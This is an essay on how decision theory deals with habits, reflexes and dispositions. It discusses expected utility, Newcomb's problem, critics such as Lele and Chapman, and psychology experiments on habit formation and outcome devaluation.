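# Decision theory and behaviour that is not chosen: habits, reflexes and dispositions

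## Choices, policies, habits and reflexes

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure of the outcome. Most decision theorists use the standard of expected utility, under which the agent should rank its options by how good their outcomes would be on average, giving likelier outcomes more weight, and choose the highest-ranked one. Philosophers and economists have treated this as an account of rational action in general, but people do many things without ranking their options. They flinch, brake, say "fine, thanks" and lock the front door without considering an alternative.

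A woman is driving down a residential street at dusk when a child's bicycle rolls out from behind a parked van. She has less than a second to react, and she moves her foot from the accelerator to the brake. An alert driver can do this in under a second, according to the University of Idaho's notes on brake reaction time, though the website Visual Expert describes a study in which the median driver took about 1.1 seconds. Either way, seeing the bicycle and moving her foot take all the time she has. If a friend asks her that evening why she braked instead of swerving, she may give an excellent reason, but she will have thought of it after she braked. What can a decision theorist say about what she did?

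### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the standard machinery. *Acts* are the things the agent can do. *States* are the facts outside her control that bear on the result. An *outcome* is what she gets when a particular act meets a particular state, and its *utility* is a number for how much she prefers it. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

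EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability of state *s*, u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in that state, and the sum runs over all the states.

In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather, an outcome she values at 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 to her if it rains and 10 if it doesn't.

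EU(take it) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave it) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take the umbrella. If her order of preference stays the same but the values change to 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and unencumbered, taking the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it comes to 4.4, so she should leave it. She therefore needs to know how much she prefers one outcome to another, as well as their order.

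The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) summarise decision theory in one line: options, plus probabilities, plus values, yield a recommendation. The options must be specified first, because the formula does not generate them. An *option* here is something an agent can, at the time of the decision, bring about by deciding to. A *choice point* is a moment at which she can compare her options and act on the comparison. The walker in her hallway is at a choice point, since she has two options and all morning to compare them.

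The driver is much worse off. She might brake, swerve left, swerve right, brake and swerve together, sound the horn, or carry on. Suppose only three yes-or-no facts matter: whether a child is following the bicycle, whether the oncoming lane is clear, and whether the road is wet. Those facts give eight possible states, so she would need 48 utilities, one for each of the six acts in each state, and she cannot work them out in the time it takes to move her foot.

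Expected utility theorists have a good answer to part of this. An encyclopedia entry titled *Decision Theory* explains that they propose maximising expected utility as a way to assess what decision procedures produce, not as a procedure itself. A rational person need only act *as if* she were maximising. Even keen advocates such as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) concede, in *Functional Decision Theory*, that the calculation would be intractable with a realistic model of the world. So the driver's lack of time is not an objection by itself. An accident investigator can go through all 48 entries the next morning and conclude that braking was the best thing the driver could have done.

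The list of options is harder to do without, because the investigator still has to decide which rows belong in his table. If no decision could have affected the driver's movements in time, then swerving was not an option for her in the sense just defined, and neither was braking, even though she braked. The table would then have no rows, and the investigator could not identify a best option.

### Dispositions, reflexes, habits, skills and policies

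If braking was not a choice, it needs another name, and there are several candidates that people tend to run together.

A *disposition* is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. Even when she is asleep or stopped at a red light, the driver has a disposition to brake for sudden obstacles, just as a wine glass is fragile while it sits in the cupboard. Disposition is the broadest of these terms and covers her temper and honesty as well as her braking.

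A *reflex* is a fast response to a stimulus that happens without a decision. It is a single event, though the disposition behind it may last for decades. A reflex can be inborn, like blinking at a fly, or learned, like stamping on the brake pedal.

A *habit* is a learned response that a familiar situation triggers, even when its result is no longer wanted. When the same driver rents a car with an automatic gearbox, she presses her left foot down for a missing clutch as she slows for a junction. She does it again at the next junction, even though she knows the car is an automatic. A habit is defined by this persistence and doesn't have to be fast. Someone who means to go to the beach on a Saturday but drives twenty minutes towards the office is also acting from habit. A movement can be both a habit and a reflex, as the driver's is if it is quick and she doesn't decide to make it.

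A *skill* is a learned ability to bring about some kind of result across varying circumstances. The driver uses a skill when she eases off the brake because she feels the tyres starting to slide. She may do this as quickly, and with as little thought, as she hit the pedal. Unlike her habit of reaching for the clutch, which persists whatever she wants, the skill can serve different aims. In an empty, icy car park, for example, she could use the same feel for the tyres to spin the car on purpose.

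A *policy* is a rule that assigns a response to every situation an agent may meet. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, it is a mapping from observations to actions. "Brake in a straight line for any obstacle, and otherwise drive on" is a policy, and so is "brake for people, never for squirrels, and otherwise drive on". With ten kinds of hazard and two possible responses to each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies. Unlike a disposition, a policy is only a rule, and it can exist without anyone following it. The driver can sincerely adopt the squirrel policy on Monday and still swerve for a squirrel on Tuesday. But someone who knew how she would respond to each hazard could write her dispositions out as a policy, even if she had never thought of them as one.

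None of this gives her a choice in the second before the bicycle, but she did have choices earlier. She chose her speed when she turned into the street, and some years ago she decided whether to pay for a course in emergency braking.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a famous case in decision theory, something about the agent that is settled before she acts greatly affects how well she does. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969.

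A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time examined her and forecast what she would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the boxes.

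| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its followers replace P(s) in the formula with P(s | a), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility:

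One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The evidential calculation favours one-boxing by a wide margin. Neal (2026) works out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that it still favours one-boxing at any predictor accuracy above 0.5005, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The player's act has no effect on the contents of the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability of a full box, say *p*, for both acts:

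One-boxing: p × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever *p* is, because she gets the thousand whether or not the million is there.

The formula with plain P(s) is therefore the causal version. Both versions give the walker the same result for the umbrella, provided that taking it is no evidence about the weather. They can give different results when an act is evidence about a state that it does not cause.

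One-boxers point out that they end up rich. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and they offer their own case against EDT. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and fatal cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking gains nothing by abstaining, since she either has the lesion or doesn't. Yet smoking would be evidence that she has it, so a straightforward follower of EDT abstains. This looks like a serious problem for EDT, but I wouldn't rely on the case too heavily.

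Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, call the case badly confused, because it works only if people are unsure of their own desires. They propose a third theory, functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure instead of a single act.

Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 survey of the profession (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*), about 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 39% towards two-boxing. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two-boxing.

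Unlike the driver, the player in Newcomb's problem has time to think. Neal stipulates that she gets ample time to deliberate after the predictor fills the boxes, with pencil and paper if she likes. Without that interval, her deliberation might influence the prediction, removing the conflict between the two theories. He dismisses as "ridiculous" a proposed set-up with less than half a second between prediction and choice. He also rules out any version that excludes everyone inclined to think carefully, arguing that nobody needs decades of scholarship on what to do if they aren't going to think much. That is a reasonable restriction for Newcomb's problem, but the driver's case is entirely about what to do without much thought.

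The puzzle still bears on her case. The predictor sees only what sort of person the player is, not what she does, so Yudkowsky and Soares use a model that links a "predisposition" to both the forecast and the act. The player's tendency and her act can therefore be evaluated separately. In causal decision theory, the tendency to one-box is well worth having, but the act of one-boxing gives up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to one-boxing if she could do so before the prediction.

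Some philosophers deny that the two can be separated in this way. Neal cites Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that the player's decision already exists before the prediction and that her deliberation only reveals it. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach the opposite one, which seems right for someone who has an hour to work through the problem. The objection is much weaker for the driver, who has no time to reconsider.

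### The rationalists

Much of the recent argument about choosing dispositions and policies comes from people outside philosophy departments who call themselves rationalists. Their community formed in the 21st century around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and Astral Codex Ten. They want to form true beliefs and to act in ways that achieve their goals, and they use expected utility as a standard for such action. In polls, very large majorities of LessWrong readers have favoured one-boxing.

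The name is easily confused with rationalism in philosophy, the view that reason can supply knowledge independently of experience, which empiricists deny. The two subjects are separate enough that PhilPeople's *Survey questions* lists "empiricism or rationalism?" and Newcomb's problem as different items. LessWrong's writers emphasise updating beliefs on evidence, so a member of the community could easily be an empiricist in the philosophers' sense.

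They are interested in decision theory partly because they hope to make better decisions, and partly because their community overlaps heavily with the field of AI safety, where anyone who builds an artificial agent has to settle how it will select its actions. Their interest also rests on a broad view of what counts as a decision. According to LessWrong's *Decision theory*, even doing nothing is an action, and people make decisions whether or not they know how they make them, so some mechanism must produce those decisions and one can ask how to improve it. On that view, the driver did decide to brake, through a mechanism she could not observe.

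## What the critics claim

Critics think that calling the driver's braking a decision stretches the word until it covers almost everything a person does. They tend to conclude that decision theory is the wrong tool for most of life, but that conclusion could rest on any of four claims:

- Most behaviour involves no decision.
- Decision theory gives no guidance when deliberation is impossible.
- Dispositions, not acts, should be the main thing people evaluate.
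- A habit of explicit calculation makes people act worse.

None of these claims follows from the others. Someone may make only a few real decisions a year, but one of them, such as leaving a marriage, may matter more than everything she did without deciding to. And calculation might harm even people who decided everything they did.

The criticism comes from several texts, most of which are not about LessWrong. Amod Lele, who blogs about Buddhist and Western philosophy, argued in *Ethics of disposition, not decision* (2018) against analytic ethics, the dominant style of moral philosophy in English-speaking universities. David Chapman, who worked on AI at MIT in the 1980s, argues on his website Meaningness against what he calls rationalism, meaning any belief in a guaranteed correct method for thought and action. That category is much broader than LessWrong. Only *Something Different This Way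 Comes*, an essay posted on LessWrong itself, criticizes LessWrong directly, and it is mostly about game theory and prediction.

### How much behaviour involves a decision

Lele built on a distinction that Ollett (2016) drew in *Nīti and the two ways of “using” texts*. "Decision-oriented" ethical theories supply a procedure, such as adding up everyone's welfare, that should lead anyone who follows it correctly to the right answer. "Capacity-oriented" theories hold that a person needs particular habits and dispositions before she can make an ethical decision. Lele sided with the second group but thought the word "capacity" still gave decisions too large a role, since it suggests that people survey their abilities and then decide whether to use them. In most cases, according to Lele, a predisposition leads to the action without any thought or decision.

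Lele argues that most thought happens unconsciously, even in mathematics, and that moral thought should be no different. The evidence comes from Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who popularised a division between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The argument also needs the premise that an unconscious process can't be a decision. But a shopper who reaches past a bruised apple for a sound one has compared the two, even if she was on the phone and couldn't tell you so afterwards.

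Chapman agrees that people rarely reason their way through ordinary activity, but he denies that this makes it mindless or automatic. One of his examples is getting a bit of eggshell out of a pan of scrambled eggs. The cook might use a fork, a spoon, her fingers or, as he recommends, a larger piece of shell. Every fragment is a little different, so she has to look at it and improvise. Moments later she has forgotten how she did it because the details aren't worth keeping. If he is right about the forgetting, people will report fewer decisions than they made. Elsewhere on Meaningness he denies that his account is a version of Kahneman's two kinds of thinking, so he and Lele aren't relying on the same psychology.

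Chapman developed these ideas with Philip Agre at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, a memo that a robotics journal published in revised form in 1990, were arguing with other AI researchers, who mostly treated a plan as a kind of computer program. On that view a clever planner writes out a sequence of basic actions and a stupid "executive" performs them. Agre and Chapman had four objections:

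- In realistic settings, working out such a plan takes an unmanageable amount of computation.
- The world changes while the robot is acting. It sets off to fetch a pen and finds the kitchen door shut, or finds another pen on a nearer desk.
- A stupid executive needs every detail spelled out, and nobody can spell out every detail.
- Something still has to work out which actual block or street the plan refers to.

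To show how people use plans, they gave three people who didn't know the area a single sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. All three found it without difficulty. The directions told them to cross Essex Street and then go left up the hill. But Essex Street had no sign near the crossing, and to go left they first had to go right, around a fence the directions didn't mention. The test was small, but it shows that a plan can help without fixing each step.

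Agre and Chapman concluded that a person uses a plan as one resource among others "in continually redeciding what to do". In a passage that Spector quotes in *Situated Activity*, they describe life as "a matter of deciding what to do now". Agre's doctoral thesis (1988) likewise treats improvisation as the main way people get along in everyday life. On Agre and Chapman's view, a person walking to the station keeps deciding what to do all the way there, which is nearly the reverse of Lele's view that the walker hardly ever decides anything.

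Part of the disagreement about such ordinary behaviour comes from the word "decision". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a family of theories that separate full-fledged action from "mere behavior". A philosopher who uses "decision" only for full-fledged action will find few decisions in a day, while a LessWrong writer will find one behind every movement. The two could agree about everything the driver physically does and still disagree about how much of it was decided.

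A better test is whether a response changes when its consequences change. If people's quick responses switch as soon as the payoffs do, people are comparing options in some way, which counts against the claim that most behaviour involves no decision. The claim gains support if the responses persist, as the driver's left-foot movement did in the rental car. Psychologists have run such tests, and have also tried to measure how much of an ordinary day people spend acting from habit.

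### Guidance when there is no time

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and the driver can divert it onto a track where it will hit one. Philosophers use the case to contrast utilitarian ethics, which favours the act with the best total result, with deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. Lele argues that a real driver wouldn't have time to weigh the foundations of the two theories before the trolley hit somebody, and would make a snap decision out of habit. Lele concludes that moral philosophers should pay more attention to the habits people train into themselves and less to emergencies that Lele calls "science-fictional".

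One reader of the post pointed out that this happens in the sitcom *The Good Place*, when a professor of moral philosophy finds himself at the controls of a simulated trolley and freezes. The scene is fictional but easy to believe.

The argument is convincing about what happens in the cab. But the conclusion that "decision theory gives no guidance" also requires assuming that a theory can guide people only at the moment they act. The trolley company's safety manager has time to compare training drivers to divert with training them to stay on the line. She can then drill them in the better response until they do it without thinking. If the drilled drivers then do better than the undrilled ones, decision theory has guided an act that no driver deliberated about.

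The claim is true of the moment the driver acts, when there are no options to rank. It would be true of emergencies in general only if nothing anyone did beforehand affected the response. Lele is unlikely to believe this, because the whole recommendation is to train better habits.

Chapman has a different complaint. He thinks that rationalists built their theories for the rare moments when people don't know what to do, and then mistook those moments for the normal condition of life. On his account, people carry on in the obvious way until they run into trouble, which happens every few seconds in videos of routine work, and they can usually see how to fix it. Occasionally they can't, as when a pan slips, the eggs land on the floor, the children are hungry, and the cook has no idea what to do.

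He does not deny that the theories give guidance. He accepts that explicit reasoning can help after a breakdown, and that modelling every action and outcome, though it takes a lot of work, is "sometimes justified". It would be absurd for someone making breakfast but might be necessary for an engineer designing an industrial egg separator. He worries that any such model covers only the possibilities somebody thought of, and a cook would not think to include the arrival of a hippopotamus. The safety manager has the same problem, because a driver she has drilled well may quickly do the wrong thing in an emergency she never imagined.

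### Judging dispositions instead of acts

Lele once took an analytic philosophy course where "How should we live?" was considered too vague, so the class asked "What should we do?" instead. Lele would rather ask what sort of people we should be. The post draws on Buddhist ethics and on Aristotle's ethics, the main source of modern virtue ethics, and both put character ahead of individual choices.

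The post also supports this with the example of someone who eats their dead dog for pleasure. The dog can no longer suffer and nobody else is harmed. Lele still thinks it is wrong, because only a certain sort of person would do that to a companion and think nothing of it.

The dog and trolley examples support different conclusions. The trolley example suggests that dispositions matter because they produce so much of what people do. An economist with no interest in character could accept that, and would stop caring about a disposition as soon as it made no difference to anything. The dog example is supposed to show that a disposition can be bad even when it does no harm. It won't persuade readers who find eating the dog merely odd, or those who think it is wrong because it is disrespectful, since they object to the act, not the disposition.

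People who act out of character are a problem for both forms of the claim. If a scrupulously honest accountant steals from a client once, her character may still be better than most people's, but the client's complaint is about the theft. Anyone who thinks the theft is the main thing to judge has a counterexample. Lele could answer that the theft reveals a flaw in the accountant that nobody had noticed, but if every bad act reveals a bad disposition by definition, then judging dispositions is no different from judging acts.

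In 2018 Lele thought that "What should we do?" was at least the right question for a robot, because a robot does calculate the best act in each case. In *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026), Lele withdrew the claim about robots but kept the one about people. One participant in the discussion underneath found even the claim about people too simple, because people govern themselves by laws as well as by virtues, and need some virtue to obey the laws.

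### Choosing to acquire a disposition

The most useful reply to Lele's 2018 post came from a commenter called Jamey, who agreed that the focus on acts was too narrow. Someone who cares about results should ask which way of living has the best expected outcome, and the answer may well be to have certain habits. But knowing which habits would be best isn't enough to have them, so they still have to ask what to do now to become more likely to have them.

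Jamey added that the answer should be whatever has the best prospects for you as you are, which may not be what an ideal person would do in your place. For example, a patient man would accept his brother-in-law's invitation to dinner and enjoy himself, but a bad-tempered man who wants to become patient would end up shouting. He may do better to suggest a short walk instead.

Ordinary decision theory can handle questions like this. Suppose the driver could take a course in emergency braking for $300, and that it would cut her chance of a serious collision over the next ten years from 2% to 1.5%. If avoiding a serious collision is worth $100,000 to her, the course is worth

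(0.02 − 0.015) × $100,000 = $500

and she should take it. The figures are invented, but she can sit at the kitchen table and compare signing up with not signing up. Note that the option here is signing up. The quicker foot is a result she hopes for, and she may not get it.

In reply to Jamey, Lele described a long-standing hesitation between two questions: what would improve me now, and what would the person I want to be do? Lele conceded that the second question isn't enough by itself, because of the "typically huge gap" between who we are and who we are trying to be, and suggested asking what to aim to do repeatedly in the future. This is closer to Jamey's position than it looks, because someone who picks a thing to do repeatedly is still choosing, but among policies instead of single acts.

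On LessWrong, *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* and its sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, also distinguish finding the best act from finding the best policy, and both from working out how to build a good agent when computing power is limited. So it is not fair to say that decision theory, as this community discusses it, is only about acts.

Lele's more ambitious reply was to another reader, who had said that setting out on the Buddhist path to virtue is itself a choice. Lele agreed that it was, "just as every decision comes out of dispositions", and said the question was where to put our focus.

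A decision can have a cause, so the driver still decides to sign up for the course, even though she surely does so because she is already cautious. If a choice that came from a disposition were not a decision, nobody would ever decide anything, and it would be pointless for Lele to recommend training better habits, because readers would have to decide to take the advice.

The rejoinder does reveal a practical limit, however. Reckless drivers need the course most but are the least likely to think so. One might put her chance of a serious collision at 0.1%. If she accepts that the course would cut it by a quarter, the same proportion as before, she will value the course at $25 and decline to pay $300 for it. Her calculation is correct, but her recklessness has led her to underestimate the risk.

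Jamey has therefore shown that decision theory is still useful to someone who accepts everything Lele says about emergencies. Lele has a good case that using it will go badly for people whose dispositions are bad to begin with. Their exchange doesn't settle whether results are all that matters, which is the question raised by the dead dog, because Jamey's reply is only about which dispositions have good results.

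### Whether calculating does harm

A decision theorist could accept all of this and still deny that thinking about expected utility makes people behave worse. Critics of LessWrong press that causal claim more strongly than any other.

Some attacks on LessWrong's decision theory are of a different kind. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares ask an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, without explaining how to work out probabilities on that supposition. He wonders why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain way. This technical objection is serious, but it would apply just as well to an agent with unlimited time to think.

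*Something Different This Way Comes* is more relevant. The essayist quotes Yudkowsky's view that decision theory applies equally whatever one's goals and options, and replies that people mostly rely on heuristics, rough rules that apply only in the right circumstances. They use them to choose dinner, steer a bicycle and think of something to say at a party. Improving one's decisions therefore largely means improving one's heuristics, and the essayist suspects that rationalists neglect this because they trust conscious reasoning more than their gut. The essay presents this neglect as one reason people so rarely find the best strategy in a real emergency.

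The essay supports this with two stories from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In one, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein tries to get a market trader in the Levant to bargain using game theory. They fail to agree on a price, and the trader asks why Rubinstein wants to change a way of bargaining that has worked for generations. In the other, a famous decision theorist agonises over a job offer from Harvard. When a colleague suggests maximising expected utility, the theorist snaps that this is serious.

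These stories are poor evidence. The first describes a single failed bargain, and traders who bargain in the traditional way must lose sales too. Taleb himself warns that the second may be apocryphal. Even if it is true, the professor refused to calculate, so calculation can't have harmed him.

The essay also suggests how the harm might come about. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard case in game theory, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet if both betray, both are worse off than if they had kept quiet. According to the essayist, people who learn to see such games everywhere start to rule out cooperation in ordinary dealings, where nobody has agreed to play and the rules of the game don't hold. For instance, a couple arguing about the washing-up can talk to each other, unlike the prisoners.

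Several LessWrong readers replied. One compared decision theory with physical theories that make some wrong predictions but are still worth using, and reported that treating people as if they had fixed values and probabilities had improved many of the commenter's own decisions. This is also an anecdote, so it roughly offsets the trader anecdote. Another reader suggested that the essay was attacking a common misreading of Yudkowsky, but granted that so many people misreading him in the same way shows at least a failure of communication. This concession matters because learning a sound theory may do harm if it regularly leaves students relying too much on formal systems.

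In a third exchange, the essayist offered the sailors' rule that a red sky in the morning means bad weather as an example of a useful but inaccurate belief. A reader objected that the rule is useful only so far as it predicts storms. The reader seems right, whatever sailors believe about the cause. If so, a defender of expected utility can welcome heuristics, keep the ones with the best results and drop the rest.

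Chapman sounds harsher about decision theory than the essayist does, but his conclusions are milder. He writes on Meaningness that utility "almost certainly doesn't exist", but that treating some real alternative as if it were utility can lead to helpful analyses. He accepts using the model where it works, but objects to mistaking it for the way people actually think.

To show that calculation makes people act worse, one would have to teach expected-utility calculation to people picked at random and compare how they fared with people who hadn't learned it. The random selection matters because people who enjoy such calculations may differ from everyone else before they learn any. If the trained group did as well or better, the claim would be false. The result could easily depend on the task, since the same training might make someone worse at haggling and better at choosing a mortgage.

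## What experiments show about habits and reflexes

The claim that most behaviour involves no decision is easier to test, and psychologists have started by counting habits. For *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave psychology students at Texas A&M University a wristwatch that chimed every hour. At each chime the students wrote down what they were doing and what they were thinking about.

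### How much of the day is habit

Wood and colleagues had 70 students keep a diary for one day and list a single activity in each entry. Another 209 students kept one for two days and could list several activities at once. The students also rated how often they had done each activity in the past month and whether they did it in the same place. The researchers counted an activity as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same location. Habits made up 35% of activities in the smaller study and 43% in the larger one. The researchers had expected this difference because students who can list only one activity tend to pick the one that needs their attention.

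Among the students studied, habits made up 88% of washing, dressing and grooming and 58% of travel, but only 32% of schoolwork and 21% of cleaning.

In the larger study, students were thinking about something else during 51% of their habits and 36% of their other activities. Habits might simply be easier, so the researchers looked separately at driving and watching television, which students did about equally often as habits and as non-habits. Students' minds were elsewhere 64% of the time when they did these things habitually and 46% of the time when they did not. One driver was thinking about not running over pedestrians, while another was thinking about everything there was to do that day.

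Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, used diaries from students and from people outside the university to estimate that about 45% of behaviour was repeated. Figures like this are now a standard way to introduce the subject. Mazar (2022), for example, wrote that people performed 43% of daily behaviours habitually, typically while thinking about something else. The word "typically" slightly overstates the finding, because the figure for thinking about something else was 51%.

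The larger problem is that the diaries didn't test for habits in the strict sense, which persist even when their result is no longer wanted. A student who buys coffee from the same café every morning because she likes it has a habit by the diary definition, but not in the strict sense if she would go elsewhere once she stopped liking the coffee.

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, distinguished habits that start an action from habits that help someone carry out an action she started for other reasons. The earlier diary studies had not separated the two. For example, a commuter might think hard about whether to drive or take the bus, and then drive to work with barely a thought. The researchers sent 105 adults in the UK and Australia six phone prompts a day for a week, asking what they were doing and how habitual and intentional it was. Habit had started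 65% of the behaviours and helped people carry out 88% of them, while 76% matched what the person intended.

The University of Surrey added in a press release that 46% of behaviours were both triggered by habit and in line with intentions. The university took this to suggest that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt the ones that don't, but the figures aren't evidence for that. Since 65% of behaviours were triggered by habit and 76% were in line with intentions, about 49% would be both if habit and intention were unrelated. Assuming the percentages all use the same cut-offs, about 71% of the behaviours triggered by habit matched an intention, compared with about 86% of the others.

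Lele could still claim the whole 65% as support, since an action can match an intention without being started by it. A decision theorist could reply that people mostly meant to do these things anyway, so a decision would have changed little.

Both sides would rely on what people report about themselves. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* warns that questionnaires may not capture non-conscious processes precisely. Chapman's cook, who instantly forgets how she got the eggshell out of the pan, could easily report that she did it on autopilot, even though she was improvising. Wood and colleagues reduced the problem by asking about the present moment and not mentioning habits until the study was over. But they suspected that students who had to write about an activity would report thinking about it more than they had.

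Using any such diary to count decisions is also problematic, because a two-hour lecture gets two entries while a hundred small choices about where to step get none. Researchers can use diaries to measure how often people repeat their behaviour and roughly what they are thinking about, but they need an experiment to find out whether someone would have acted differently if the consequences had changed.

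### Spoiling the reward

The standard experiment is the *outcome-devaluation test*, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how it works:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters spoil the pellets for the rat. They let it eat until it is full, or they make it feel sick after eating them.
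3. They put the rat back with the lever and count how often it presses. No pellets arrive during this test.

The food tray has to be empty because if spoiled pellets kept arriving, any rat would eventually learn to stop pressing. Without them, a rat can press less only if it already knows what the lever produces and how little it now wants that food. *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science) quotes Dickinson's definition of a goal-directed process, which requires the agent to represent both.

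After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want. After extensive training they keep pressing, and psychologists call this behaviour a habit. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, the most influential explanation is that practice strengthens a direct link between the situation and the response, until this link has more influence than the rat's knowledge of what the lever does.

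Why would a brain work this way? In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a mathematical model in which two systems estimate what an action is worth. The *model-based* system looks ahead, using what the animal knows about which actions lead to which results. The *model-free* system just keeps a running score for each action and adjusts it after each result, along the lines of

new score = old score + α × (reward − old score)

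where α sets how quickly the animal learns. Suppose the lever has a score of 10, α is 0.1, and a spoiled pellet is worth 0. The model-based system can mark the lever down to 0 as soon as the pellets are spoiled. The model-free score only drops to 9 after the first bad pellet, and after ten of them it is still about 3.5.

In Daw, Niv and Dayan's model, the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action. Early on, this is usually the system that looks ahead, because it makes better use of limited experience. But looking ahead takes a lot of computation and introduces errors of its own, so after long practice the running score can become more reliable. An expected utility theorist should welcome this account, because it says the animal forms a habit when the habit's estimate is more reliable.

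### Trying to give people habits

If people form habits as rats do, then enough practice should make them keep responding for things they no longer want. When de Wit and colleagues set out to show this, only one published experiment had succeeded, a 2009 study of 31 people by Tricomi and colleagues. They made five attempts, with 304 people in all.

| People | What they learned to do | Shorter practice | Longer practice | How the result lost its value |
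|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid an unpleasant noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture | Some coins now cost points |
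| 64 | Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| 51 | Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

In the coin experiment, every participant did both amounts of practice, each with different pictures. The other experiments compared separate groups, and the last two copied Tricomi's procedure closely.

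In all five experiments, people responded less for the result that had lost its value, though in the two snack experiments they still pressed for it fairly often. When the experimenters disconnected one wrist, for example, responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the wrist that could still get a shock. Longer practice made no reliable difference in any of them. The noise experiment came closest to showing one, but the people who had practised most were, if anything, more flexible than those with half as much practice. In the coin and snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if practice made no difference as if it did.

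De Wit and colleagues chose group sizes that gave them about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as Tricomi's. In every experiment, some participants kept responding for things that had lost their value, so they don't conclude that people have no habits. They suggest that three days of pressing keys for M&Ms may have been too little practice, and cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. They also suggest that the test mostly measures how well people can override a habit, not how strong it is.

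*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the later attempts to repeat the snack experiment. Pool and colleagues ran it at several sites, and Gera and colleagues ran it with participants in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had done. Neither team found an effect of longer practice. In both studies, most people in each group kept pressing for the food they had just filled up on, and both teams concluded that a single day of practice was enough to create a habit.

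Vázquez-Millán and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation. Someone full of M&Ms may keep pressing the key because she wants some for later, because she is bored, or because she thinks the experimenters will be pleased if she wins a lot. In each case she presses the key because of what she expects to get from it, not out of habit.

To test this, the researchers ran a version with 107 students in which the rewards were money and the unwanted result cost the student money. Longer practice again had no effect, and this time most students stopped pressing when they should. Those who kept pressing tended to be the ones for whom the devaluation hadn't worked properly, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data and found that apparent habits there, too, depended on how well the experimenters had put people off the food. Continued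 pressing is therefore weak evidence that a person didn't decide to press.

Some attempts to induce habits in people have succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that a phone game played in daily life made people less sensitive to devaluation as training went on. Oddly, the people who engaged most with the game, and so got the most practice, were more likely to stay flexible. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses in about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one version and 30% from another, and nobody has yet compared the task with other tests of habit.

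The human results also fit poorly with the idea that habits come from model-free learning. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when a result lost its value, as the 2005 model would suggest. But how much people relied on model-free learning didn't predict whether they failed to adjust. In the phone game, model-free learning was associated with flexible behaviour, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. The model may still be right about rats, or about habits much older than three days.

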